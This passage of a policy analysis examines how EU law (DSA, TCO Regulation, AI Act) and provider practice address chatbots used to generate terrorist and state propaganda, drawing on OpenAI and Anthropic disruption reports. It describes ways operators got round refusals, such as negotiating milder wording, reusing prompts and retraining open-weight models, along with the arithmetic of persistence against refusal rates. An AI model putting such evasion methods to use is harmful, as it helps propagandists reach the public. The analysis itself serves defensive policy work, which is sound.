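The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the extra duties, so these duties did not yet apply in early December 2026. News reports disagreed about the deadline. Euronews gave the end of November, while The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gave the end of December.

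If ChatGPT's search function often led people to an Islamic State website, OpenAI would have to recognise the problem and reduce it, but it could choose how. No official could use the designation to have an individual answer withdrawn. Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

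### Search is covered, but chat may not be

The 159.1 million figure covers only users of ChatGPT's search function. An OpenAI spokesperson had earlier confirmed that the company's published EU figures exclude all other uses, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays Politico's example of how this could limit the DSA, which should apply when somebody asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

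Terrorist propaganda raises the same problem. Suppose the bomber's admirer asks ChatGPT for recent news about the attack. ChatGPT searches the web to answer, so the DSA's extra duties apply. He then asks for a message praising the bomber, in ten different styles. ChatGPT can write that without searching the web, so it is less certain that the duties apply, even though this kind of request matters most for generated propaganda.

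One way to close this gap is to treat the whole chatbot as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as a search index even when it is offline, because people ask it questions and it returns information from its training data. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading of the law would exclude more than half.

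The legal expert Joan Barata had objected to such a broad reading before the decision, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that the law should distinguish helping users search from delivering elaborated answers. The DSA's method of counting users also refers to "indexed" information, and a model working offline has no index in the usual sense. Lorente and Gardhouse's comparison is reasonable for factual questions but much less convincing for the admirer's second request, since he isn't looking for existing information.

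The DSA requires a company to assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function could count as a related system. This more modest route would not require classifying generated text, such as a poem, as a search result.

The Commission has limited designations to part of a service before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. But a person using WhatsApp can tell a channel from a private chat, whereas ChatGPT can search without being asked and mix the results with its own text in one answer. Separating search from chat would be difficult, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to attempt it. The regulatory news service MLex reports that a cross-party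 group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

Even if the chat function counts, OpenAI could argue that showing an answer to one person does not "disseminate" illegal content. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a chatbot creates a comparable risk because it can produce illegal material on demand and adapt it to the user, although they accept that ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to amplify that material. Their argument shows that the harm could be as serious, but not that showing someone an answer is "dissemination". The risk to public security may be a better legal basis, because the DSA lists it separately and it doesn't depend on how many people see an answer.

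The dispute also affects what researchers can learn. They have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but most conversations are private. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask how many people request terrorist propaganda and how often the model refuses. The answers would start to fill the gap in evidence about how much propaganda people make with AI. OpenAI might object that the data is confidential or would reveal trade secrets, or that the chat function falls outside the designation.

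### Why the one-hour rule misses a private answer

The TCO Regulation covers services that store user-provided material at the user's request and make it available to the public. An ordinary chatbot answer doesn't fit this description, because the model writes it in response to the user's prompt and only that user sees it.

This changes when the admirer copies the answer into a post on a social network. He has now provided the text, the network stores it and the public can read it, so an authority can order the network to remove it within an hour. OpenAI may never hear about the order, and the conversation remains in the admirer's account, where he can ask for another version.

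### The argument that ChatGPT is also a hosting service

Lorente and Gardhouse think that focusing on ChatGPT's answers leaves out other material it stores. They find two kinds of information that meet the DSA's definition of hosting, which is storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user.

ChatGPT stores users' prompts so that they can return to a conversation and continue it. Few people open ChatGPT to store something, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that users implicitly request storage because the service could not work properly without it. They point out that the DSA's preamble requires a "direct request" for making information public but doesn't use that wording for storage.

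The other is custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with instructions and uploaded files. The user expects OpenAI to keep these until he deletes them, so he is clearly asking OpenAI to store them. He can also list a custom GPT publicly for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that most custom GPTs meet the definitions of both a hosting service and an online platform, but that prompts don't meet the second definition because ChatGPT doesn't show them to the public.

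Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that the hosting definition cannot cover large generative models, because the model, not the user, produces the text. They also relied on a 2011 judgment about eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose a host's protection if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text is even less neutral. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that answers are not hosted content. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether prompts and custom GPTs are important enough to determine how the law treats the service.

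Their paper is about the DSA, and its argument applies only partly to removal orders. The preamble to the EU's TCO Regulation requires the user to directly request both storage and publication, so an implied request to store a prompt would probably not be enough. But the preamble also applies the law to services that store and publish users' material even if the service's role is more than technical and passive. The point about neutrality might therefore deprive OpenAI of its protection from liability without exempting custom GPTs from removal orders.

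That protection is why Stan welcomes the search-engine label. She argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content. The danger is probably smaller than she suggests, because the DSA's exemption for hosts covers only information that a user provided. OpenAI could invoke it for a bomb-making manual that someone uploaded to a custom GPT, at least until it learned about the manual. Its claim would be much weaker for instructions that its own model generated.

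### What a removal order could reach

No court appears to have decided how the TCO Regulation applies to a chatbot. On the wording of the law, the position looks roughly like this:

| Material | Stored and made public at a user's request? | Could an order to OpenAI reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in a private chat | No | No |
| The user's saved prompts | Stored, but not public | No |
| A conversation shared through a link | Yes, if the user posts the link publicly | Probably |
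| A publicly listed custom GPT | Yes | Probably, for the parts the public can see |
| A terrorist website that ChatGPT links to | Yes, but by another company | No, the order would go to the website's host |

Shared conversations are a close case. A ChatGPT user can create a link to a conversation, which anyone can then open without the user's approval. Lorente and Gardhouse think this falls short of publication because ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations. But the TCO Regulation expressly covers file-sharing services when people use them to make files available to the public. A file can reach a large audience through a link without appearing in any directory, and Islamic State's supporters spread much of their propaganda this way.

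If the admirer posts a shared link to his conversation on an open Telegram channel, the position seems much the same. OpenAI could argue that he did not provide the text because its model wrote it. But he would clearly be the provider if he copied the same words into a post, and it would be strange if he could avoid a removal order by sharing a link instead.

Removing a custom GPT is more valuable than removing a single message, because it can prevent future messages. Suppose an Islamic State supporter publishes a custom GPT that turns any news story into a message praising the group. An order against the custom GPT would stop everyone from using it, which an order against a single message would not do.

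However, the authority would have to show that the custom GPT contains terrorist content. A description that glorifies an attack would be enough, as would a manual that users can open. The supporter's instructions to the model are harder to use as evidence, because the public normally sees only the name, the description and the answers. An instruction such as "rewrite the news in a heroic tone" might not be terrorist content even if an official could read it. If the custom GPT were removed, the supporter could set up another, or users could type the same instructions into an ordinary chat.

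Repeated removal orders might have a wider effect if they led the Irish authority to find OpenAI exposed to terrorist content, because OpenAI would then have to take specific measures. But those measures would apply only to the services that the TCO Regulation covers. OpenAI might have to screen public custom GPTs and shared conversations but not private chats, where people would generate most of the material.

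### The AI Act's duty to mark output

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to model providers whether or not they store anything for the public. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

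The marks must be robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible. This limit matters most for text, because a short message has little room for a hidden pattern and loses any attached metadata when someone copies it. The duty also covers open-weight systems, but a person who runs one at home may be able to switch the marking off.

Under the AI Act's preamble, labelling content as AI-generated should not influence the decision on whether it is illegal, so a label does not make an official's assessment any easier.

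People who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose that the material is artificial. The duty does not cover personal, non-professional use of AI, which may exempt a lone supporter. Someone prepared to publish incitement to a bombing is also unlikely to comply with it.

### Whether the code of practice covers propaganda

The AI Act has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is capable of creating systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread on a large scale. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce these risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

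The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet these duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, but the duties in the Act still apply to it. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

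Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to propaganda. The code uses the term for strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A government that used a model to write different false stories for millions of voters would fit this description well, but a supporter who made one video glorifying an attack would not.

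When providers assess their models, the code directs them more clearly to large influence campaigns than to terrorist propaganda. The rules on removal have nearly the opposite focus, since they cover terrorist videos but not most state influence campaigns.

The code covers terrorist material to a limited extent, since signatories must consider illegal, violent and radicalising content when they look for further systemic risks. They need to go further only if they conclude that the risk is systemic, which depends on the model's capabilities and the scale of the possible harm. A provider might reasonably decide that its model adds little to what supporters of terrorist groups can already do with older ones. Each provider could reach that conclusion about its own model even if all the models together made propaganda much easier to produce.

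The AI Act and the DSA also overlap. According to the AI Act's preamble, a company that builds a model into a very large platform or search engine can normally rely on its DSA risk management to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, which avoids duplicate work. But if OpenAI's DSA assessment covered only search, and regulators accepted it for the AI Act too, neither law would lead to a proper examination of the chat function. The preamble makes an exception for significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover, so the Commission could insist on a separate assessment.

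### What the law does not require of a model provider

Suppose the admirer gets all 10,000 versions from a chatbot, and the provider's staff discover this the next day, before he has posted any of them. The law on terrorist offences applies to him once he publishes a message with the intent to incite an attack. The provider did not share that intent, and its model showed the text only to him.

No EU law specifically required the provider to make its model refuse the request. The duties to reduce systemic risk may lead it to build in such refusals, but they don't set a standard for terrorist content or a maximum failure rate. The provider also didn't have to search private conversations for propaganda. After the discovery, no rule on terrorist content requires it to close the account, and no authority can use a removal order to make it do so.

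The provider also has no general duty to warn anyone. The DSA does require hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. This duty applies to a chatbot only if storing prompts makes it a hosting service, which is unsettled. Even then, a request for propaganda would not usually reveal such a threat, though a prompt describing a planned attack could. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents concerns harm such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure, and 10,000 unpublished messages have caused neither.

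Platforms could use the messages to prepare for the uploads, but the provider does not have to send them the texts or their fingerprints. It also does not have to preserve the texts for investigators, although a hosting provider must do so after a removal order. These laws also do not require it to publish how often people ask for terrorist content or how often its model supplies it.

A smaller provider does not have to carry out the risk assessments under either law if its chatbot has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU and its model does not count as a systemic risk. It would have to mark the 10,000 versions as AI-generated, but it could lawfully let the admirer request more.

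## What a model provider can detect, stop and share

No EU rule requires the provider in that example to close the admirer's account, but it can do so under its own terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already ban propagandists on this basis and publish reports on selected cases. The propaganda in their 2026 reports comes mostly from governments and commercial agencies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse, which do not include terrorist propaganda. The cases therefore show what a provider can do about a customer who produces propaganda for months, rather than a lone supporter who needs only one afternoon and leaves much less evidence to find.

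### Seventy newsrooms and one account

One case in Anthropic's report is a network of about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and concluded that the agency changed its politics to suit its customers, though Anthropic could not confirm who they were. The operators used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories, sometimes with opposite slants for different audiences. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the articles, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them.

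On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, a sign of coordination that an attentive reader could have noticed. But only the provider could see the prompts, which all specified the same technical format, exact lengths and three or four internal links per article. The sites also shared a technical set-up that led back to a single Claude account.

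Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, built new detection methods based on the operation's behaviour, and published a sample of the web domains and X accounts so that other companies could act on them. It found little sign of a real audience. It rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from One to Six by how far their material spreads. Category Two means that the material appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the network's own accounts.

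Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, but although the audience was still small, the network had already published thousands of articles. Anthropic's report covers operations that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the account apparently stayed open for at least eleven weeks after the telltale articles. The ban left the articles online, but it stopped a whole network from using that account with one decision. Europol's unit would have had to assess the 8,913 articles individually, and could have referred only those that were terrorist content.

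### A tip about a radio station

A tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, investigators who track the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group, led Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. The investigators had reported that Wagner created and funded a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to prepare the station's daily output. He told the model to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove signs of AI writing. He also used it to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia and to forge government documents.

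Most of the scripts looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so their wording alone would not have exposed him. The investigators could see the station and its backers but not the Claude account, and Anthropic needed their information to start its review of the account and confirm who was involved. It then removed the account and the organisation and built automated detection for similar behaviour. Because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it, Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

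This is the closest published equivalent of a referral to a model provider, but the tip came from private investigators rather than the police, and Anthropic does not say what form the tip took. The ban cut off the operator's access to his writing tool, but he still had the radio station.

### What one provider sees of an operation

A provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts and followed them to the institute's website, whose articles did not come from its models. Of the 36 articles it checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026)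 points out that an operation may also divide its work between several AI models. In that case, no single provider has the full record.

Even a partial view of an operation can reveal a lot to a provider. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. The operation ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Much of the centre's output seems to have been their own honest research, so a classifier that looked for AI-written text on its website would have found little.

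The companies' own ratings, including one from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), can be set side by side:

| Operation | Main use of the model | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | Short comments and cartoons | One |
| LKM's fake newsrooms | Thousands of news articles | Two |
| A Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Voter targeting, about 1,000 fake accounts, false dossiers | Two |
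| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting its website | Low Three |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Scripts, contracts, forged documents | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports | Five |

The operation with the most AI-written articles is near the bottom. The radio station already had listeners, and Dark Clark's operators said they had placed false stories in news outlets. These cases fit the argument that an audience is harder to get than text, but the companies chose them because they were notable and rated them themselves, so the table can't show how far AI propaganda spreads on average.

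An earlier case complicates this a little because the model helped find an audience. In 2025 an influence-for-hire group used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts and to decide when they should engage with other people's posts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that they reached tens of thousands of real accounts, though this figure doesn't measure persuasion.

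### Refusals

A provider's first control is to train its model to refuse requests for terrorist propaganda. A refusal prevents a version of that material from being generated, without human review.

In the published cases, refusals mostly stopped the worst request but did not end the operation. Claude refused to help the operator in Bangui name real people as militants to provoke action against them, so he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic also reports that the Malaysian platform's operators responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and continuing to build. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying and to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user who wanted that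 campaign also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations.

These cases don't give a refusal rate, because the companies were describing accounts they already suspected. To measure one, a tester would send a model a fixed set of requests for terrorist content and a matching set of lawful requests, such as one for a news report on a bombing mentioned in the first set, and count the mistakes in both. The lawful requests are needed because a model that refused everything would make no mistakes on the first set but would be useless to journalists.

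The test should also allow for persistence. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for terrorist content, and each attempt is independent of the last. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then:

- after 100 attempts: 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%
- after 300 attempts: 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

A refusal rate of 99% gives weak protection against someone who wants a single message. It gives much more against someone who wants 10,000, because he would need about a million requests if each attempt were independent. In practice he could need fewer, because he can reuse a wording that works or have a model with weaker safeguards reword one successful message.

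### Classifiers and account bans

The second control is a classifier that checks prompts and answers. A provider can run it in time to block an answer before the user sees it, or later over an account's whole history.

The customer's history gives the provider an advantage over platforms. A platform has to assess 10,000 versions as separate posts, perhaps from thousands of accounts, while the provider has another chance to notice the same customer with each request. A classifier with only a 1% chance of correctly flagging each request would almost certainly catch an account that made 10,000 of them. If the admirer spread the requests over 1,000 accounts, with ten each, the classifier would catch only about 96 accounts, and staff would have to find the rest through shared payment details, phone numbers or prompts.

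Operators try to hide such links. Anthropic found that they used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, as well as foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and intermediary services. But they also reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and this repetition can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated.

The provider can ban an account once it has identified it. A ban probably hurts the operator less than Telegram's removal of Islamic State accounts hurt the group in 2019, because a chatbot account has no subscribers to lose. The operator can load his saved instructions into a new account or a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists a Russian operation called "Stop News" under recidivist activity. A ban is still worthwhile, since it slows the operator down and helps the provider learn what to look for next, but it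 probably won't cut output for long unless other providers recognise the same operator.

### What AI companies share, and with whom

Model providers can report what they detect to other companies and the police. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and OpenAI told the relevant authorities about Dark Clark and an Iranian operation that it banned at the same time. Neither company's account makes clear what the authorities received or whether it included conversations.

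Several AI companies belong to bodies that deal with terrorist content. Anthropic is one of five GIFCT members that offered AI services at the end of 2025. GIFCT requires members to handle reports and appeals, so Anthropic should already have the basic channels needed for referrals. GIFCT says the companies that use its hash database, or are preparing to, focus primarily on user-generated content, and it does not list Anthropic or OpenAI among them. Members can also receive threat briefings and alerts about attacks. *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026) mentions a working group on the threats and opportunities of AI.

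Membership of other bodies is patchier. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). The French model provider Mistral AI joined the EU Internet Forum in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Fight against illegal content, five new organisations join EU Internet Forum*. OpenAI also belongs to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a separate body for fraud. These memberships bring the companies into meetings and commit them to general aims, but don't give them a common list of banned propagandists.

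A warning can also fail to reach a platform that needs it. LKM's network promoted its articles on X, which left GIFCT in 2025, so a warning sent only through GIFCT would not have reached X.

The EU's plans contain little about model providers. Ministers and companies discussed generative AI at the EU Internet Forum's 2024 meeting, which called for ways to detect and label AI-generated content. The European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists the measures they agreed in March 2026: a voluntary crisis framework with early-warning alerts, an information package on nihilistic extremism, and action days against extremist networks, antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred. It includes no measure for model providers. In its February 2026 agenda, the Commission promised shared threat indicators and faster cooperation to identify AI-generated propaganda, but it named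 only platforms, law enforcement and researchers as partners. It intends Europol's future hash database for member states and hosting providers, and a chatbot company may not count as a hosting provider.

Model providers could also contribute to a hash database, though for now this is only a possibility. A provider that found the admirer's 10,000 pictures before he posted them could hash them all, and platforms could then block even the first upload. Somebody would still have to check that the pictures were terrorist content, and the texts would need a different method, such as matching by meaning.

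### Designing a referral to a model provider

Suppose Europol's analysts find 50 of the admirer's posts. They can send the platform a referral listing the 50 web addresses, and the platform's staff can look at each post. The same addresses are only a clue for a model provider, which can't delete the posts and must first find out whether any of its users generated them.

The analysts may not know which provider to ask. A watermark could identify the company whose model made a picture, and careless operators sometimes leave traces, as DC Weekly did when it published a notice naming GPT-3. Plain text usually contains no such clue. The analysts could send the text to every large provider, but each would then have to search its customers' conversations for a message that at most a few providers had produced.

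A match would not prove much either. A journalist may have pasted the same message into a chatbot to translate it, or a moderator may have asked what a slogan meant. The provider would need to check that its model wrote the text before it first appeared in public. Even then, the provider should look for signs of an innocent purpose, such as writing a novel or preparing a training exercise.

In the table below, the first two columns describe practice and the third is a proposal.

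| | Referral to a platform (practice) | Tip about the radio station (practice) | Referral to a model provider (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A public web address | An operation and the people behind it | A public item and the account that generated it |
| Evidence | The item and the offence it appears to fit | An outside investigation, checked against account records | The item, the offence, and a reason to think this provider's model made it |
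| Who decides | The platform, under its terms | The provider, under its terms | The provider, after a person has reviewed the match |
| Remedy | Deletion | A ban and new detection methods | A warning, a ban or a changed safeguard |
| Effect on the next version | None, unless the platform also acts on the account or the file | Harder to make with the same provider | The same, or harder for every user if the safeguard changes |
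| Notice | Reasons for the removal | None mentioned | Reasons, delayed if they would harm an investigation |
| Appeal | A complaint to the platform | None mentioned | A human reviewer, then an outside body |

Changing a safeguard is the most powerful remedy and the one least like deleting a post. If the provider trains its model to refuse anything resembling the admirer's request, people unknown to the police will find such messages harder to generate, but so may historians, novelists and teachers. A referral about one person would then set a rule for millions of users without a public decision. The provider should therefore decide separately how to respond to the referral and whether to change the safeguard, and should test any new safeguard on lawful requests before introducing it.

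The legal basis for such referrals is also uncertain, because the Europol Regulation covers only referrals of "internet content". A public post that ChatGPT wrote is internet content, so Europol could perhaps refer it to OpenAI as well as to the platform. But "internet content" is a poor fit for an unpublished conversation.

This design would mostly not cover state influence campaigns, because they often involve no terrorist offence. Providers could keep acting against them under their own terms of service, with tips from researchers such as those in the Bangui case.

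### Police requests and private conversations

Police can already read the content they refer to a platform, and usually so can anyone else. When they make a referral to a model provider, however, they are asking the company to look at what a person wrote to a chatbot and showed to nobody. People use chatbots to ask about illness, religion and politics, and to try out ideas they later reject. An unpublished draft does not count as public provocation under EU law.

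Critics object that referrals let the police work through private rules instead of the law. With chatbots, referrals could also help the police avoid the procedures for obtaining evidence. If a provider answered a voluntary referral with a user's name and conversations, the police would get information that might otherwise require a court order. This is plausible, because Europol once wanted companies to be able to answer referrals by pointing out a person's other accounts.

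Supporters would reply that providers already examine suspicious conversations and tell the authorities about some of them. The companies currently decide alone when to do so, and WDBO reports criticism that they are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A formal procedure could add limits to this practice, which now has few.

Companion requests could also greatly increase the number of searches. If national authorities had sent these requests to each of five model providers for only 1% of their almost 190,000 referrals since July 2023, the providers would have had to run about 9,500 searches in total.

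General scanning would be worse. If 1,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU generated terrorist propaganda, a classifier with the platform's error rates from the earlier example would flag about 160,000 people. More than 99% of them would be innocent, and someone might read their conversations to confirm it.

Whether a formal procedure protected users would depend on its details. These safeguards would address the main dangers:

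- The police must start from a public item that fits a terrorist offence. They may not ask who has been discussing a subject.
- The provider tells the police only whether it acted. It hands over names or conversations only under a legal order, or where somebody's life is in danger.
- The provider's reviewers open only the conversations that match, and discard matches that turn out to be innocent.
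- The user learns the reason for a ban and can have a person who was not involved review it.
- An independent body checks a random sample of referrals, including those that the provider rejected, and publishes the error rate.

Some of these would make referrals less useful. The first would probably have excluded the tip about Radio Lengo Songo if it had come from the police, because that investigation concerned an influence network. The second would keep investigators from learning early about a person preparing 10,000 messages. That loss seems acceptable in a voluntary system, since the police could still seek a court order when they had grounds to suspect a crime. The exception for danger to life needs a careful definition, or providers may use it for anything that mentions violence. The European Commission says EU regulators are preparing practical advice on hosting services' existing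 duty to report such threats. That advice could also help chatbot companies.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Refusals, account records and bans all require a company that runs the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account that a company could ban, and no company sees the prompts. The developer can train the model to refuse terrorist requests before release, but users can retrain it to comply, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

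OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. Yet the two Chinese operations in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why. Providers can evidently still catch some operators who have an alternative. If refusals and bans became more effective, more of those operators might switch to local models. A propagandist who changes models keeps all his followers, though the quality of his content may fall. DC Weekly managed with GPT-3, so propaganda of that kind does not require the newest model.

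Companies that host open-weight models still have some influence over how people use them, depending on the service they offer. Many people pay a company to run an open-weight model because their own computers aren't powerful enough. That company processes the prompts and answers, so it can use classifiers, ban accounts and receive referrals much as OpenAI can.

A site that only distributes model files can track who uploads and downloads them but not what anyone generates with them. It could remove a model that a user had trained on Islamic State propaganda, or one whose description advertised it for making such material. It could also share a cryptographic hash of the file so that other sites could block exact copies, but a small amount of further training would change the hash. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined GIFCT in 2025, so at least one software distributor can already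 exchange warnings with platforms.

A removal order would probably cover only part of such a page, because a model file is not one of the kinds of material the TCO Regulation lists. A description that glorified an attack, or sample outputs that urged people to repeat it, could qualify. The authority could order the site to take those down, and the site might then remove the model under its own rules.

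Deleting a popular model because a few people misuse it would be much harder to justify, since most people use it lawfully and the misusers would keep their copies. Once a propagandist has a copy, the first company that could notice his messages is the platform where he posts them.
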